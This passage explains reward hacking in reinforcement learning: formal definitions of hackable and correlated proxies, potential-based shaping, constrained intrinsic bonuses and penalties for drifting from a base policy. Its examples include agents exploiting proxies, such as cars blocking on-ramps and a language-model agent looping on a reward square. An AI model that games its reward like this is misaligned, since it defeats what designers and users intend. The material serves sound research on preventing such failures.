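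In every case except the "maximally curious" AI, people found the problem by looking at something the agent did not train on, such as a game score, an answer key or a video.

Many of the departures also arose when training took the agent beyond the situations the designers had in mind, and the reward stopped matching what they wanted. In Pong, longer rallies go with better play until the agent prolongs them instead of trying to win the point. Agreement between a model's answers is likewise a sign of correctness, but not once the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Two formal definitions of reward hacking, one much stricter than the other, help to explain this.

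### When two rewards never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the strict definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average return under two different rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases one and decreases the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the agent by one of them never makes it worse by the other.

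Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, the proxy never conflicts with the owner's reward.

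That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it can either clean the kitchen, or flip a coin and clean the attic on heads. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the proxy, while flipping the coin is worth ½ on average under both. A robot that maximises the proxy will therefore flip the coin, although the owner would be better off with a clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every pair of rewards is hackable if the agent can choose from all policies, including stochastic ones. The only exceptions are pairs that rank every policy in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same value.

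The proof is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. Suppose two rewards are unhackable. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise has a return that rises steadily with λ under both rewards. Under each reward, any other policy has the same return as this mixture at some value of λ. If those values were 0.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second, the mixture at λ = 0.5 would have a higher return than the policy under the first reward and a lower return under the second. That would make the rewards hackable, so the two values must be equal for every policy, and both rewards must rank policies the same way.

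Considering only policies that are near-optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because the same result holds for them. Some useful proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem about finite lists.

The 2026 paper also extends the idea to world models, which matters for agents that train on a model's predictions, as in the Crafter experiments. A world model is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. Exploitability is again almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from all policies, and for world models even limiting the agent to a finite list offers no general guarantee against it. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which a looser form of safety holds.

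The strict definition is useful mainly as a warning. Under it, a robot that solved climate change but neglected the dishes would count as evidence against a dishwashing reward, even though training on dishes is very unlikely to produce such a robot. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. Their theorem covers only fixed rewards, and a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns, so the theorem applies only to the curiosity reward as it stands at a given moment.

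### When a proxy fails only under pressure

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base the second definition on how designers choose proxies. They argue that designers picture some ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving, and pick a reward that fits it. They call the policy that produces this behaviour the base policy. A proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

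Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy produces four behaviours:

| Behaviour | How often | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 3 | −1 |

The proxy averages 1.2 and the true value 0.8. Both have a variance of 0.96, and their covariance is 0.24, so r is 0.24 ÷ 0.96 = 0.25. The proxy exactly matches the true value for 90% of ordinary behaviour, and D is the other 10%. An agent that maximises the proxy always chooses D, so its proxy reward rises from 1.2 to 3 while its true value falls from 0.8 to −1.

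Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

This definition distinguishes a hacked proxy from a reward that was never a proxy. In the Atari game Atlantis, curious agents scored below random play. With random play as the base policy, that counts as reward hacking only if surprise and score were correlated during random play. Otherwise, curiosity was just a poor choice of reward for getting a high score. Whether a case counts as hacking also depends on the base policy chosen, since an agent can beat a random player and still do far worse than a person.

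More training on a faulty reward doesn't necessarily correct the behavior it produces. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in small grid worlds, where the agent receives a visible reward and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers intended. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off the same arrow square to collect its reward, much like the boat in CoastRunners. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They think the models were skilled enough to find a rewarding routine early, and so stopped looking for a safer one.

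### What a task reward makes possible

If the task has its own reward, designers can add an intrinsic bonus in ways that limit the harm the bonus does. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, illustrates the problem with a cyclist who has to reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the cyclist gains 1 from every round trip and can repeat it forever. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist with a similar reward rode in circles around its starting point.

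Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A move forward still gains 3, but a move back now loses 3. A round trip therefore costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

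The same cancellation happens over a whole run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

When the added rewards are summed over a run, every potential except the first cancels out. The returns of all policies that start from the same situation therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If a run can end, the potential must be zero at the end. Apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only change that preserves the best policy in every environment.

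Most intrinsic rewards don't have this form. A novelty reward, for instance, gives the agent a bonus for entering a new room and subtracts nothing when it leaves. Researchers have since developed corrections that keep such a bonus from changing which policy is best.

Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), use a constraint instead. Their agent maximises the task reward plus the bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that best value in advance, so they train a second policy on the task reward and use its return as an estimate. The main agent learns from

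(1 + α)e + i

where e is the task reward, i is the bonus and α sets how much extra weight the task receives. If the main agent earns less task reward than the second policy, α rises. With a step size of 0.1 and returns of 8 and 10, for example, α goes up by 0.2. If the main agent earns more, α falls and the bonus matters more.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, using the novelty reward RND as the bonus. They estimated a 65% chance that an agent trained this way would outscore one trained on the game score alone. With a fixed-weight RND bonus, the chance was 49%. The fixed bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt performance in James Bond, and the constrained method matched whichever approach did better in each game. Preliminary results with a curiosity bonus were less consistent.

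Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the bonus for each situation. A small network learns to raise it where surprise tends to come before task reward and to lower it elsewhere. They report faster and steadier learning than with a fixed weight in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

All these methods protect only the task reward, so they would not have ruled out the NetHack agent's hallucinated Oracle.

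### How much a bonus changes behaviour

A guarantee about the best policy doesn't determine what an agent will do after limited training. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) examined this in MiniGrid. They trained agents on the task reward alone and with three bonuses: one for rarely visited situations, one for acting unpredictably and one for curiosity. They also trained agents with a corrected version of each bonus, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

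To compare two agents, they added up the differences in the share of time each spent on every square. A result of 0 means identical shares, and 2 means that the agents had no squares in common. A result of 0.8 means that 40% of one agent's time would have to move to other squares to match the other agent. These are the differences from agents without a bonus, before and after the correction:

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
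|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Unpredictable actions | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The correction brought the agents closer to the no-bonus agents in only five of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about the best policy rather than the policy the agents have learned so far.

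A large difference isn't necessarily bad either. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, two of the ten agents without a bonus failed to learn the task, while all the agents with a bonus for rare situations or for curiosity succeeded. FourRooms is a clearer case of distraction. The goal could be in any of four connected rooms, and all three uncorrected bonuses lowered the average task reward. Agents with the curiosity bonus spent much of their early training in the first room and its neighbours and seldom found the goal.

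Some of these differences are probably due to chance. In RedBlueDoors, the bonuses for curiosity and unpredictable actions had a weight of just one millionth, which should hardly matter, yet agents trained with them differed from the no-bonus agents by 0.77 and 0.99. The study doesn't report how much two agents trained without any bonus differ from each other, which would be a helpful comparison.

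### Why the guarantees disappear without a task reward

Setting the task reward to zero removes the protection from each method, but in different ways.

With potential-based shaping as the only reward, every policy that starts from s₀ has a return of −Φ(s₀). All policies are then equally good, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy still holds but has no practical value. Turning a curiosity reward into this form would also remove the agent's reason to explore.

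The constraint used by Chen and colleagues has the opposite problem. Every policy earns zero task reward, so every policy satisfies the constraint. Because the two policies' task returns never differ, α does not change, and the agent maximises only the intrinsic reward.

Nguyen and Nguyen's method cannot learn how to weight the bonus when an agent trains on intrinsic reward alone. It relies on a correlation between surprise and later task reward, but the task reward here is always zero, so there is no correlation to find. The weight drifts back to its preset value.

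These methods all fail because they limit the intrinsic reward by comparing it with a task reward, which intrinsic-only training lacks. To limit an agent's behaviour without a task reward, designers need another source of information about what they want.

### Staying near trusted behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the base policy, where the proxy is known to work reasonably well. If p is how often the new policy produces each combination of situation and action, and q is how often the base policy does, they measure the distance between the policies as

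χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

The agent then maximises

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. In the example with four behaviours, λ is about 0.95:

| Policy | Proxy reward | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
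| 25% B, 50% C, 25% D | 2.0 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.0 |
| Always D | 3.0 | 2.85 | 0.15 | −1.0 |

The mixed policy is very close to the best one under the penalised objective, and its true value is higher than the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement. Here the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.9, and the only information it uses about the true values is their average, their spread and their correlation with the proxy.

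But the mixed policy produces D, the harmful behaviour, 25% of the time instead of 10%. The average improves because the agent stops doing A and does more of C. If D were an accident that designers could not accept at any frequency, a better average would not make the mixed policy acceptable.

The researchers tested the penalty in five environments, including a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. There the true reward was the patient's health, while the proxy favoured saving money on insulin. These are the true rewards in thousands, where higher is better:

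| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty for different actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty for different situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty has to cover the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the base policy, but the differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which can only be identified using the true reward, so they somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve without it.

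This remedy requires a base policy worth staying near and an estimate of r, but not a full task reward. To estimate r, someone has to judge at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour. If r is close to zero, the penalty cancels any possible gain from the proxy, and the agent does best by copying the base policy.

The penalty for departing from the base policy also fits badly with curiosity and novelty rewards. These rewards are often highest in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, where the penalty is strongest. The proof requires the agent to avoid anything the base policy never does, so it can't cover an agent whose purpose is to find something entirely new. A designer can let the agent explore a little beyond familiar behaviour, but the guarantee weakens the further the agent goes.

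### Other remedies and what they need

A quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues mention as an alternative, limits the proxy's influence without using r. It keeps a chosen fraction of the base policy's behaviours, those with the highest proxy rewards, and picks from them at random. If the fraction is half, the mix in the example becomes 20% B, 60% C and 20% D, with a true value of 1.2, and no behaviour becomes more than twice as common as before. If the fraction is a fifth, the agent splits its time between C and D, and the true value drops to 0.5, below the base policy's 0.8. The designer therefore still has to know how selective the agent can safely be.

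Designers can also forbid certain actions or outcomes, but they must then list what to forbid. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. For a curious robot in a kitchen, listing the things it must not break may be easier than defining useful exploration, but the robot will also look for surprising outcomes that nobody thought to list.

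People can correct the reward as problems appear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy, which rules out reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This approach needs feedback that reflects the true objective, but people who judge short clips can miss the point of a game, as the Atari experiments with human comparisons showed.

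Designers can tell a language model what they want. In the boat race, Çağatan and Zhao told one Qwen3 model that its task was to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without any such instruction, so the instruction helped less than the ability to work out the purpose of the track. These models received no training in the race, so the result doesn't show whether a model would still follow the instruction if it were trained on a reward that favoured something else.

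Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing that policy before deploying it. This is also practical for curiosity-driven agents. The test needs some measure of the true objective and must include the kinds of situation the agent will meet after deployment.
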